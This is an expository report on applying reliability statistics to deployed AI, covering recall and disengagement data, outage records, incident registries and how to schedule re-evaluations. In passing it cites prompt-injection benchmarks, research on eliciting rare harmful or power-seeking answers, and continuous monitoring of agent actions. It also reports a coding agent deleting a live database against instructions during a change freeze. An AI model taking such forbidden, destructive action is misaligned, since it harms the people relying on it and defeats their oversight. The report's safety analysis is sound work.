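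Use can also jump at an update. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI优化GPT-5.6 Sol并放宽使用限额* (2026) that after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to all users, its overall traffic reached about twice the previous peak. If traffic doubles and weekly incidents rise from 10 to 20, the rate of incidents per query hasn't changed, but an operator who counted only incidents per week would blame the update.

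### When the kind of use changes

A query count gives a one-line question and a day of autonomous programming the same weight. *A Failure Model for Equipments Undergoing Complex Operation*, an older paper, addresses a similar problem in machines with two clocks, so that the chance of failure depends on both total running time and the number of runs. An AI agent might likewise have a hazard of 0.001 per hour of work plus a 0.0005 chance of failing at the start of each task. After 100 hours, the chance that it had failed would be 10% if it had done 10 long tasks and 45% if it had done 1,000 short ones.

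The probability p is also an average over everything that people ask a model to do. Suppose ordinary questions cause a failure one time in a million, while tasks in which the model may edit files cause one in 10,000. If the share of file-editing tasks rises from zero to 10%, p becomes about eleven times as high, even though the model and the number of queries are the same. If that share grows steadily with the total number of queries, β will be close to 2 even on the query clock.

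New users, tools and permissions can all have this effect. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI noted that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much a year earlier. Sycophancy presumably does more harm there than in a request for a recipe. An operator can count different kinds of use separately and estimate a hazard for each, but only after noticing that a new kind has appeared. Counting queries therefore corrects for the amount of use but doesn't solve the harder problem of detecting new kinds.

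### Forecasting rare failures from the number of queries

Some queries are far riskier than others, but this doesn't change β if each query is a fresh draw from the same mix. The hazard per query is then constant and equal to the average risk. That average may be hard to estimate, because a few very rare queries can contribute most of it. If 1,000 test queries cause no failures, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the average is below about 0.3%, which would still allow about 300 failures in 100,000 queries.

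*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each test query by estimating its elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. A query that gets a safe answer almost every time might still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. The paper then uses the highest probabilities among the test queries to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set.

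The forecast relies on a pattern in the highest elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −ln Q(n) tends to fall as a power of n, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies it by the same factor. For example, if one query in 100 has a probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴, −ln Q(n) has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 queries should have a probability of about 0.002, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 0.017. In practice, the method fits a line to the ten highest probabilities on a transformed scale.

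They tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50, mostly on probabilities so small that the absolute error was under 0.02. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The method also worked fairly well at forecasting whether some system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions.

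With errors this large, the method can't give a precise inspection date, but it can show an operator that a test without failures doesn't make a large deployment safe. Jones and colleagues found that the chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even when no single query is very risky. They suggest using the method during deployment to estimate how much longer a model can run at low risk. The estimate is in queries, so the operator needs a forecast of use to convert it into a date. If use starts at 100 queries a day and grows by 100 each day, the model would reach a total of 100,000 queries on day 45 and a million on day 141.

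The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries and always drew the test and deployment queries from the same source. Jones and colleagues point out that real attackers adapt to a model and that users find new purposes for it, so past queries may not represent future ones. The elicitation probabilities also apply to only one version of the model, so the operator has to measure them again after an update.

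## What do failure records from deployed AI systems show?

Most public failure records for AI systems come from regulators, companies' status pages and collections of news reports. The records for medical devices are the most like those engineers keep, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes the date it cleared each product and the date of any recall by the manufacturer.

### Recalls of medical devices

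Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the FDA's recall database for 950 AI-enabled devices. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them a total of 182 times. Lee and colleagues used the Kaplan–Meier method, which calculates the risk of recall at each age from the devices that had been on the market that long. A device cleared last year and not yet recalled is therefore a censored observation. They estimated that 96.6% of devices remain free of recalls after one year, 93.5% after three years and 91.8% after five.

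The paper doesn't fit a Weibull distribution, but two of these percentages are enough to calculate a shape. Because −ln S(t) equals (t/η)^β, dividing its value at five years by its value at one year removes η:

5^β = ln(0.918) / ln(0.966) = 0.0856 / 0.0346 = 2.47

β = ln(2.47) / ln(5) = 0.56

The average hazard in each period falls accordingly:

| Time since clearance | Devices without a recall | Average hazard per year |
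|---|---|---|
| First year | 100% → 96.6% | 0.035 |
| Second and third years | 96.6% → 93.5% | 0.016 |
| Fourth and fifth years | 93.5% → 91.8% | 0.009 |

With 60 recalled devices, the 95% interval for β runs from roughly 0.44 to 0.72, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the falling recall rate. The true uncertainty is larger because recalls come in clusters. One fault can lead a company to recall several products, and publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The curve also describes only the first five years, so the η of about 400 years that it implies is not a reliable forecast.

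An engineer would call this infant mortality, but it doesn't show that any device became safer. Suppose 6% of devices had a constant hazard of 0.65 per year and the other 94% had a constant hazard of 0.005. The shares without a recall would then be 96.7%, 93.5% and 91.9%, almost exactly the published figures, so differences in frailty between devices could account for the whole decline in the recall rate.

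Lee and colleagues also report that 43% of the recalls came within 12 months of clearance, about double the rate for all devices cleared through the same FDA pathway. Part of that gap may reflect how new the AI devices are. The FDA has cleared more of them each year, and a device cleared in 2023 could not yet have been recalled in its fifth year. The Kaplan–Meier figures allow for this, so they are better evidence of an early peak.

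### A second study with a different shape

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, fitted a Weibull model. They followed 903 devices from the FDA's list until August 2024, by which time manufacturers had recalled 43. Half of those recalls came within 458 days of authorisation. In the model, all devices share one shape parameter, and each device's characteristics multiply its hazard. Because they had more than 30 characteristics to explain only 43 recalls, they used a Bayesian method, which combines the data with starting assumptions, and chose assumptions that pull weak effects towards zero.

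The main text doesn't give the fitted shape, but it does give predicted risks for a baseline device. If that device had no clinical study behind it and no reported problems, its chance of a recall was 0.42% within 30 days, 1.23% within 90, 2.47% within 180 and 4.91% within 365. The same calculation as before, with the first and last of these figures, gives

β = ln(0.0503 / 0.00421) / ln(365 / 30) = 2.48 / 2.50 = 0.99

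The predictions for a device with a clinical study give a shape parameter of 1.00. The fitted hazard is therefore practically constant, while the survival figures from Lee and colleagues imply a hazard that falls by about three-quarters in five years. With 43 recalls, the 95% interval around 0.99 would run from about 0.7 to 1.3 at best, which barely meets the other interval.

Both studies started from the FDA's list, so they must share most of their devices, and the difference probably comes from how each study handled them. Lee and colleagues found 17 more recalled devices, though their list was only 47 devices longer and their search only three months later. They may have matched devices to recall notices more loosely. If the additional recalls happened soon after clearance, they would lower β.

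The other likely cause is the adjustment for device characteristics. The survival curve from Lee and colleagues pools every device, while the shape in the Weibull model describes devices with the same characteristics. Some of those characteristics identify a small, very risky group. About 40 devices had a field safety notice (a manufacturer's announcement of corrective action) in one of 18 European countries, and manufacturers had recalled 15 of them in the United States. For a device with such a notice, a reported problem in use and no clinical study, the model predicts a 48.8% chance of a recall within a year, equivalent to a hazard of 0.67 per year. This is close to the 0.65 of the risky group in the example above. If the adjustment separates such devices from the rest, the shape should move from 0.56 towards 1, as it did when Proschan analyzed each airplane separately.

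I find this explanation plausible, but the adjustment has a serious weakness. The model treats a safety notice as a trait the device has had since authorisation, but the notice comes later and may well concern the same fault that led to the American recall. The estimate for the risky group is also extremely uncertain, with an interval from 10% to 98%. A simple check would be to fit the Weibull model to the same 43 recalls without adjusting for device characteristics. A shape near 0.56 would mean that the adjustment explains the difference, and a shape near 1 would suggest that the difference comes from how the two studies counted recalls.

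### What a recall measures

Neither shape describes only the behaviour of AI models, because 29 of the 43 recalled devices combined software with hardware. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of all such devices but only 2.1% of software-only products (14 of 664). Fourteen recalls are too few to estimate a shape precisely, since an estimate of 1 would have an interval from about 0.6 to 1.7. The baseline device in the predictions also combines software with hardware, so its 4.91% risk is well above that of a typical AI product on the list.

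The causes of the recalls are just as mixed. Lee and colleagues count 109 recalls for errors in diagnosis or measurement, 44 for delayed or lost function, 14 for physical hazards and 13 for biochemical ones. In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) sorted 162 recalls by recorded root cause. Software accounted for 46% of them, compared with 9% of recalls for medical devices in general. Manufacturers were still investigating another 23% of the 162.

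Of the 75 software recalls, 68 were for design faults and seven were for later software changes or poor control of those changes. A design fault has been in the product since clearance, so the recall date shows when the company acted on it, not when the device became unsafe. A falling recall rate may therefore mean that companies find the obvious faults first, as in the reliability growth of ordinary software. Chen, Teng and colleagues also note that the system for starting recalls is often slow. If a company corrects a model through a routine update that it doesn't label as a recall, the correction doesn't appear in Lee and colleagues' data.

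Neither record gives a β clearly above 1, so neither supports replacing a medical AI product because of its age.

### Self-driving cars

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads to report each disengagement, in which the car leaves autonomous mode because the technology fails or the driver needs to take control. They also report how far each car drove every month. Analysts can therefore calculate failures per mile, but they can't calculate a comparable rate for most other AI systems.

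Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, studied 479 disengagements by four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, later analysed the same events with a simpler model that estimates the monthly change in each company's rate per mile. The intervals below follow from their standard errors:

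| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Change per month | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, because its cars drove 2.7 million miles while Zoox's drove fewer than 100,000.

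Failure rates clearly fell for Cruise and Pony AI. Cruise's fell by 7% a month, a pace that halves the rate in less than ten months. The records don't establish a trend for Waymo or Zoox, but their rates may still have changed. Waymo's interval runs from a 72% fall to a 28% rise over two years.

Hong and colleagues were more optimistic about Waymo, describing a decline from about 0.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles to about 0.05. Pan and colleagues' later analysis is more cautious because it accounts for extra variation in the monthly counts. A standard Poisson model assumes that the variance of a count equals its expected value, but the variance of Waymo's counts was about twice that. Pan and colleagues therefore increased the standard error from 0.011 to 0.016. They recommend that Waymo's analysts keep monitoring rather than report progress.

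Pan and colleagues use β for the monthly trend, the change in the logarithm of the rate from one month to the next, and not for a Weibull shape parameter. A β of zero therefore means a constant rate.

In the earlier study, Hong and colleagues multiplied each car's mileage by a baseline rate that changes over time. They tried three formulas for that rate, including the Weibull growth model that engineers use for ordinary software. They compared the formulas by AIC, a score that measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters, where lower values are better. The Weibull formula had the lowest AIC of the three only for Pony AI, but for the other three companies it was within two points of the lowest, which is too close to choose between them. A flexible curve with no fixed formula scored at least 13 points lower than every formula for Waymo and at least 19 points lower for Pony AI. Those two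 companies' rates probably changed too irregularly for any simple formula to describe.

Pony AI's fitted β was 0.63, with an interval from 0.38 to 1.04. The interval includes 1, but in a growth model even a β of 1 means a falling rate. The fitted rate fell from about 10 disengagements per 1,000 miles to about 0.1. However, every event in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove very little, so the steep early decline depends on them.

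The study's starting date is also arbitrary. It counts time from 1 December 2017 for every company, although Waymo's project had been testing cars since 2009 and Zoox joined the California programme only in 2017. A different starting date would give a different Weibull β for the same events. The companies also kept developing their technology, so the records cover four repairable systems and contain no information about how a driving system performs if nobody changes it.

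Disengagements are an imperfect measure of safety too. A driver who doesn't notice a dangerous manoeuvre won't take over, so it won't be recorded. A company can also lower its disengagement rate by moving its cars to easier roads. Hong and colleagues had no data on speed or on whether the cars were on busy streets or freeways.

### Outages of language-model services

Companies that offer language models report outages on public status pages. Chu, Talluri and colleagues collected these reports for eight services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI up to August 2024 (*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, 2025). ChatGPT had 70 outages in 19 months, averaging 74 minutes each, and Claude had 30 in 14 months.

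Three problems complicate a Weibull fit to the gaps between failures in these data. ChatGPT's outages and incidents became more frequent as visits to its website grew, so a shape parameter fitted to gaps measured in days would partly reflect popularity. Failures at OpenAI and Anthropic also followed strong weekly and monthly cycles, which a Weibull hazard can't reproduce. Finally, Chu and colleagues measure the time between failures from when staff announce that they are investigating one incident to when they announce the same for the next, but only 381 of the 542 incident reports (70%) include that announcement.

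Published fits can be misread as evidence of wear. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025) fitted dozens of standard distributions, including the Weibull, to the number of machine-learning service outages per day, week or month, not to the time between outages. The wrapped Cauchy distribution, which statisticians normally use for angles, fitted the monthly counts for each cause well. If a Weibull curve had fitted best, its shape parameter would have described how much the monthly counts vary. Like the 2.29 that Weibull found for fly ash, it would not have been a sign of wear.

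The number of recorded failures also depends on who reports them. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) compares user and operator reports for web and cloud services, and finds that users report more frequent but shorter failures. Operators seem to leave out problems that affect few people.

According to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, the analytics company Ookla counted days on which users reported more than ten times as many problems as on a service's median day. Together, four major AI apps had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, of which 39 were Claude's. Some of this rise may come from user growth, because if the median covers the whole 16 months, a service that gained many users will pass the threshold more easily towards the end.

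### Why an outage is not a behavioural failure

Companies' internal records give a better idea of what goes wrong. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents in Microsoft's generative-AI cloud services from 2020 to early 2024 and classified the severe ones by their main symptom. Of these, 49.8% were slow or failing services, 35.7% were failed deployments, and only 14.5% were cases in which the service ran normally but returned something invalid, such as poor answers or text that a content filter should have stopped.

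Even these cases don't necessarily involve a fault in the model. The study assigns every severe incident to one of five causes: infrastructure, configuration, code bugs, customer mistakes and operator mistakes. Faulty graphics processors, for instance, made some models produce gibberish. There is no separate category for failures that came purely from what the model had learned, perhaps because on-call engineers rarely treat a model's bad judgement as an incident.

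*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) found much the same in 156 severe incidents at Microsoft between April and June 2025. About 60% were failures of the software that runs the models, many of them timeouts, and another 20% were infrastructure failures. In 74% of the incidents, users' requests returned a general server error.

A server error is hard to miss. On 10 April 2024, users began reporting an unusual number of problems with ChatGPT at about 17:30. OpenAI's staff were investigating by 17:56, and they fixed the fault within three hours. A model that has become sycophantic is harder to notice because it answers every request promptly and returns no error code. At Microsoft, people reported 38.3% of generative-AI incidents before any automatic monitor did, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services. Users often had to point out problems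 such as invalid answers.

Re-evaluation is meant for failures that stay hidden, so the inspection formula should use the rate of lasting behavioural failures, which status pages don't provide, instead of the outage rate. ChatGPT had about one outage every eight days. With that rate and the costs from the earlier example, $20,000 per inspection and $5,000 per day of undetected failure, the exact formula would recommend a test every seven days. Those tests would miss nearly all the outages, because outages typically end in little more than an hour.

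### Incident databases

Databases of AI incidents include behavioural failures, but they draw heavily on events that somebody chose to publish. When *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* examined the AI Incident Database in 2021, 72 of its 126 incidents concerned reliability, and 29 of those 72 involved deaths or injuries. The true share of reliability failures that hurt someone is probably lower than two in five, because journalists report serious failures and seldom write about minor ones.

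The most detailed collection for AI agents is a catalogue of 487 records, which Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, compiled from 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and press reports. They began with 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates. Each record says how the event became public and whether it harmed anyone:

| How the event became public | Records | Real harm |
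|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the field | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability that someone disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

More than half of the records, 285 of 487, are vulnerabilities or demonstrations, and only five of these harmed anyone. None of the 285 has a time to failure in the engineering sense, because their dates depend on when a researcher looked for a weakness and published it.

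A few publishers also have a large influence on the results. Kumar and colleagues calculated that 24% of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted involved real harm. Without the ten largest sources, the figure would be 40%. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, so recorded failures could rise in a given month just because that site published more. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, and they acknowledge that this interest could affect which cases they collect and how they classify them.

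The registry lacks three things needed for a failure clock. It doesn't record exposure, meaning the number of agents in use or the hours they worked, so nobody can turn its counts into rates. The fields that Kumar and colleagues describe include the vendor and the kind of system but not the model version, so an analyst can't restart the clock at an update. It gives dates of disclosure rather than dates of failure, and some of them are imprecise. Kumar and colleagues state that the registry can't be used to estimate failure rates. Pan and colleagues agree, and would use incident reports only to classify causes until someone publishes them with exposure data.

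A delay between a failure and its disclosure can badly distort the estimate of β. For example, dating the March 2026 cut in Claude Code's default reasoning by Anthropic's correction would place it 34 days late.

Suppose a service has incidents at a constant rate for a year, and each enters a database three months after it happens. At the end of the year, the database contains nothing dated to the first three months, and the incidents from the last three months are still missing. A power-law fit to a long list of this kind gives a β of about 1.9, although the true value is 1. Even a delay of one month raises β to about 1.3. An analyst could easily mistake this for deterioration. (The same bias affects recalls, but it pushes β up, so slow reporting can't explain the low value of 0.56.)

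Recording the date a failure began, as well as the date someone reported it, would remove most of this error. Pan and colleagues want more detailed logs for AI agents that define the failure in advance, measure exposure in task-hours or tool calls, and record the version of the model, its memory and the rules that limit its actions. Their example is the California programme, where mileage made it possible to distinguish improvement from a change in use. They know of no public repository that keeps such logs for agents.

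The existing registry is more useful for deciding what a re-evaluation should contain. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which an attacker hides instructions in the data that an agent reads. Those cases correspond to only three of the registry's 12 types of system, and none resembles the registry's 92 failures that happened without an attacker. Running only InjecAgent, however often, would not test for such failures. For example, in July 2025 a coding agent at the software company Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to leave everything alone.

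## How can re-evaluation be scheduled without assuming wear-out?

An operator can calculate a test interval from a constant failure rate and two costs, then add tests after events that may have changed the risk. Some AI companies already test both on fixed dates and after such events, but they chose the dates for other reasons.

### How AI companies set their dates

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has analysed publicly. It also does so within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. These rules set dates for reports but not for tests,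 so a new report could include old results for an old model.

Anthropic's original policy called for evaluations every three months. In the 2024 entry of the policy's public history, Anthropic (2026) reports that one round finished three days late because its teams were still improving how they drew out the models' capabilities. The company then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". This reason concerns the quality of the tests and would apply however often a model fails.

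OpenAI also uses a six-month interval in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with a Californian law and with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. For its most capable models, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the Model Report, which records its assessment of the model's risks. It doesn't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, it will update the report sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example after further training that changes what the model can do, riskier uses, or a serious incident.

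New attacks or better tools can make an unchanged model more dangerous, and it may take a test to find out whether they have. OpenAI partly recognises this by treating any single measurement of a model's capabilities as a lower bound. An operator who copies the exemption for unchanged capabilities should therefore apply it only after at least a quick test with current tools.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers severe risks, lists events that bring a model into its scope, including the release of any new frontier model, a significant change in how people can use an existing one (such as publishing its weights), and an update that brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is also based on capability levels. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its core tests early-warning evaluations, and says it applies safeguards before a model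 reaches a critical capability level. In maintenance engineering, such evaluations would be called on-condition inspections. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares companies' policies, counts nine that address how often to evaluate.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI ties its interval to a failure rate, but a single incident can still change a company's routine. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training for two weeks and greatly extended its monitoring after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that an upcoming model might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI could not have calculated a schedule from that one event or that one test result.

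### From records to an interval

An operator who wants to use failure data could proceed as follows:

1. Define the failure before collecting any data. For example, a customer-service model might fail when its score on a set of real requests drops three points below its score at release, and a second run confirms the drop.
2. For each deployment, log the start date, the amount of use and the version of everything that affects the answers, including the weights, system prompt, tools and stored memory.
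3. Test the failures for a trend, using queries as well as days if use is growing.
4. Fit a constant rate and a Weibull or power-law model, and keep the constant rate unless the other model fits clearly better.
5. Calculate the interval from the rate, the cost of a test and the cost of a day of undetected failure.
6. List the events that call for a test whatever the date.
7. Repeat the calculation after each change to the system, comparing the failure rate before and after.

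Pan and colleagues recommend recording the results of such a process in a "reliability case" before giving a system more autonomy. The case should cover what the system should do, under what conditions, what counts as a failure, what the evidence is and what would make that evidence out of date. They also recommend tying any reported incident rate to a specific version of the measurement method, because a different task sample or grader can change the result. If the operator replaces the test questions and the model in the same week, either change could cause a lower score.

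Step 7 will often give no clear answer. Suppose an operator sees nine failures before a change and four after it, over equal amounts of use. If the change had no effect, a difference at least that large would still arise by chance about 27% of the time. The operator would need much longer records, or a very large effect, to show that one update had made the model more reliable.

### Nine failures in 1,800 days

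Suppose an operator runs ten deployments of a model for 180 days each, or 1,800 deployment-days, and tests each one every 30 days. The tests find nine hidden failures, and the operator repairs each one. The failure rate is 9/1,800, or 0.005 per day. With the costs from the earlier inspection example, $20,000 for a test and $5,000 for each day of undetected failure, the best interval between tests is again 40 days.

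Only the ratio of the two costs matters. Here a test costs as much as four days of undetected failure, and an operator may find that ratio easier to judge than either cost in dollars.

The 95% range for the rate runs from about 0.0023 to 0.0095 per day, because nine is a small number of failures. The interval is less uncertain than the rate:

| Rate | Failures per day | Best interval | Extra cost of testing every 40 days |
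|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range | 0.0023 | 59 days | 8% |
| Estimate | 0.0050 | 40 days | none |
| High end of the range | 0.0095 | 29 days | 5% |

So the operator can safely start with 40 days. The range assumes that the nine failures were independent.

The exposure should also exclude the time a deployment spent in a failed state, because it can't fail again until someone repairs it. With tests every 30 days, each failure lasted about 15 days before a test found it, so the nine failures took up about 135 of the 1,800 days. Dividing by the remaining 1,665 days raises the rate to 0.0054 per day and shortens the interval to 38 days, which is too small a change to matter.

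Nine failures are too few to estimate β precisely. The standard error is about a third of the estimate, so a 95% interval would exclude 1 only if the fitted β were above about 1.9 or below about 0.5. For estimates in between, the operator should keep assuming a constant failure rate. If the fit did suggest that the failure rate rises steeply with age, the operator would have to rule out growing use, a mix of model generations and changes tied to calendar dates before shortening the interval between re-evaluations as the model ages.

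An operator can use the same formula to work out how rare hidden failures would have to be to justify copying the intervals that companies use. If a test costs as much as four days of undetected failure, a three-month interval is best when hidden failures occur about once in three years, and a six-month interval is best when they occur about once in 11 years. Anthropic and OpenAI may face quite different costs, so these figures don't show that their intervals are too long.

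### When updates already call for tests

Suppose the company updates the model every 42 days and runs a full evaluation each time. A scheduled test on day 40 would come two days before the next evaluation. By then an average of 0.2 failures have begun, so finding them two days earlier saves 0.2 × 2 × $5,000, or $2,000, which is less than the $20,000 the test costs.

At a constant failure rate, a scheduled test saves the most on day 21, halfway between updates, but it saves only about $11,000, which is less than the test costs. The operator should therefore drop the scheduled tests and rely on the update evaluations. If the true failure rate were at the high end of the range, the day-21 test would save about $21,000, just enough to cover its cost.

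Once 40 days have passed since the last evaluation, each further day of delay costs an average of $1,000 in hidden failures. The scheduled test is worth running if the next update is more than 20 days away, half the normal interval. OpenAI's exemption for models it will replace within a month follows similar logic. An operator who uses such a rule should also set a final date for the test, because updates often come later than planned.

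This calculation assumes that failures are equally likely to begin at any time in the 42 days. If updates cause failures, more failures will begin early in that period. Suppose the rate is 0.01 per day for the first 14 days after an update and 0.0025 per day for the other 28. The average is still 0.005 per day, but an average of 0.14 failures have begun by day 14, and without a test each would stay hidden for another 28 days. A test on day 14 saves about $19,600, almost as much as the test costs.

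A cheaper test would clearly save money. If a quick check costs $2,000 and catches half of the failures, running it on day 14 saves about $9,800. OpenAI allows for "light touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have changed, and uses the results to decide whether it needs new safeguards or a new report. Its *Preparedness Framework* similarly separates automated tests, which OpenAI can run on every covered model, from "deep dives" such as expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to make the model misbehave.

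An update evaluation can replace a scheduled test only if it would find the same failures. Developers usually test a new version before release, using a fresh copy and a standard set of questions. Such a test can't reveal a deployed agent's corrupted memory or a fault in the servers that will run the new version. For those failures, an update doesn't reset the time since the deployed system was last tested.

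### When a test misses half of the failures

For the model without regular updates, if each test catches only half of the failures present, the right response depends on why it misses the others.

If the misses are a matter of chance, a failure that escapes one test may be caught by the next. It takes two tests on average to find it. With tests every 40 days, a failure lasts about 20 days until the first test and another 40 on average after that, so the total cost doubles from $1,000 to $2,000 a day. The operator can reduce this by testing more often. If a test catches a share q of the failures, the best interval is

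τ = √(c_i / (λc_d(1/q − ½)))

which is the usual formula when q is 1. When q is ½, it gives 23 days and a cost of $1,732 a day.

A more accurate test might be better value. A test that caught every failure would be worth up to $60,000, three times the price of the unreliable one. At $40,000, the operator would run it every 57 days and spend $1,414 a day. Anthropic's 2024 decision to test less often but more thoroughly can therefore make sense, if the extra time improves the tests.

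If the test can never detect certain kinds of failure, testing more often won't reveal them. The nine recorded failures are then only those the test can find, and perhaps nine others went unnoticed. The best interval for the detectable failures is still 40 days. The others last until a user complains or an update happens to remove them, and the operator can shorten that time only by changing the test.

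To find out which problem a test has, the operator can break copies of the model on purpose, for instance by restoring an old faulty prompt or deleting part of an agent's memory. Running the test several times on each copy shows whether the test misses that fault occasionally or always. The planted faults should resemble real ones, so past incidents are a good source.

### When no failures have been seen

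If the operator had found no failures in 1,800 days, the estimated rate would be zero and the formula would recommend never testing again. A better approach is to ask how high the rate could be. At a rate of λ per day, the chance of seeing no failures in n days is e^(−λn). This falls to 5% when λn is about 3, so with 95% confidence the rate is below

3/n

For 1,800 days, the upper bound is 0.0017 per day, and putting it into the inspection formula gives an interval of 69 days. The operator will probably test more often than necessary, but the interval can lengthen as the record grows:

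| Deployment-days without a failure | Upper bound per day | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 450 | 0.0067 | 35 days |
| 1,800 | 0.0017 | 69 days |
| 7,200 | 0.0004 | 139 days |
| 12,500 | 0.00024 | 6 months |

Four times as much experience only doubles the interval between tests. At these costs, justifying a six-month interval takes about 34 years of deployment without a failure. A hundred deployments could accumulate that in about four months, but only if they fail independently, and copies of the same model may not.

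The bound also applies only to failures the tests could have found. An operator who ran no tests for 1,800 days and received no complaints has no grounds for using the bound.

### Why a catastrophe has no useful failure history

For the worst failures, the 3/n rule requires more operating experience than is practical to collect. Showing with 95% confidence that a model causes a catastrophe less than once in 10,000 years of deployment would take 30,000 catastrophe-free years. A thousand independent deployments would need 30 years to reach that total, and the model would have to stay the same throughout.

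Waiting for data is also unacceptable, because the aim is to prevent even the first event. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the risks it tracks most closely to be "net new", meaning that people couldn't cause the same harm without advanced AI. There is therefore no earlier record from which to estimate a rate. OpenAI accepts that it may need safeguards against "harms that have never been realized".

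Another of its criteria, that the harm be immediate or impossible to stop once it has begun, rules out the inspection formula, which assumes that damage builds up while a failure stays hidden. For example, a test the day after a successful biological attack would not prevent any of the harm.

An operator also cannot estimate risk by multiplying the rate of minor failures by their average cost. Pan and colleagues define risk as the probability of a violation times its expected severity, but warn that for AI agents most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. Suppose a typical violation costs $1,000, but one in 10,000 costs $1 billion. The average is then about $101,000. An operator who has recorded 100 violations has a 99% chance of having seen none that cost $1 billion, and in that case would estimate an average of $1,000.

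The operator can schedule a search for conditions that make a catastrophe possible, such as a dangerous capability or a safeguard that no longer works. Engineers would call these hidden failures, because they can exist for some time before anyone exploits them. The interval between searches depends on how quickly such a condition could develop. In the earlier example, better tools raise a model's score on a test of hazardous skills by 10 points a year, and its developer considers 50% unsafe. If the developer acts at 40%, there is a year between the warning and the limit, so a test every four months leaves at least eight months to respond. If a single new tool raised the score past both levels at once, scheduled tests would give no warning, and only a re-evaluation triggered by the tool's release could catch the change in time.

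Where even a short delay could be disastrous, a company can monitor the model continuously. In August 2026, OpenAI described a system that checks the model's internal activity at every token it generates and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. But this kind of monitor looks for harmful actions such as unauthorised access, so it wouldn't reveal that a model's medical advice had become outdated.

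### What fixed dates catch and what triggers catch

A trigger for re-evaluation works only if someone notices the event. Drift, new attacks and unannounced changes by a provider can all raise the risk without an obvious signal. A test on a fixed date can find the resulting failures whatever their cause, which is the best argument for keeping scheduled tests even when the operator has many triggers.

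Fixed intervals are also easier for outsiders to check. Anthropic could identify a delay of three days in 2024 because its policy named an interval. Under its current policy, Anthropic hires an outside reviewer about once a year to assess whether it has followed its procedures. A reviewer can easily see whether a report came out within six months, but would find it much harder to check whether a company had "reason to believe" that a model's risks had changed and failed to act.

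A fixed calendar doesn't account for what has happened since the last test. If a faulty update goes live the day after a six-monthly evaluation, the fault could last almost six months. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence about an AI system expires when its model, its tools or the documents it draws on change. They want the operator to record every such change and retest the parts it affects. When a system improves itself, they also treat each lasting self-update as a repair that needs its own version number and independent tests.

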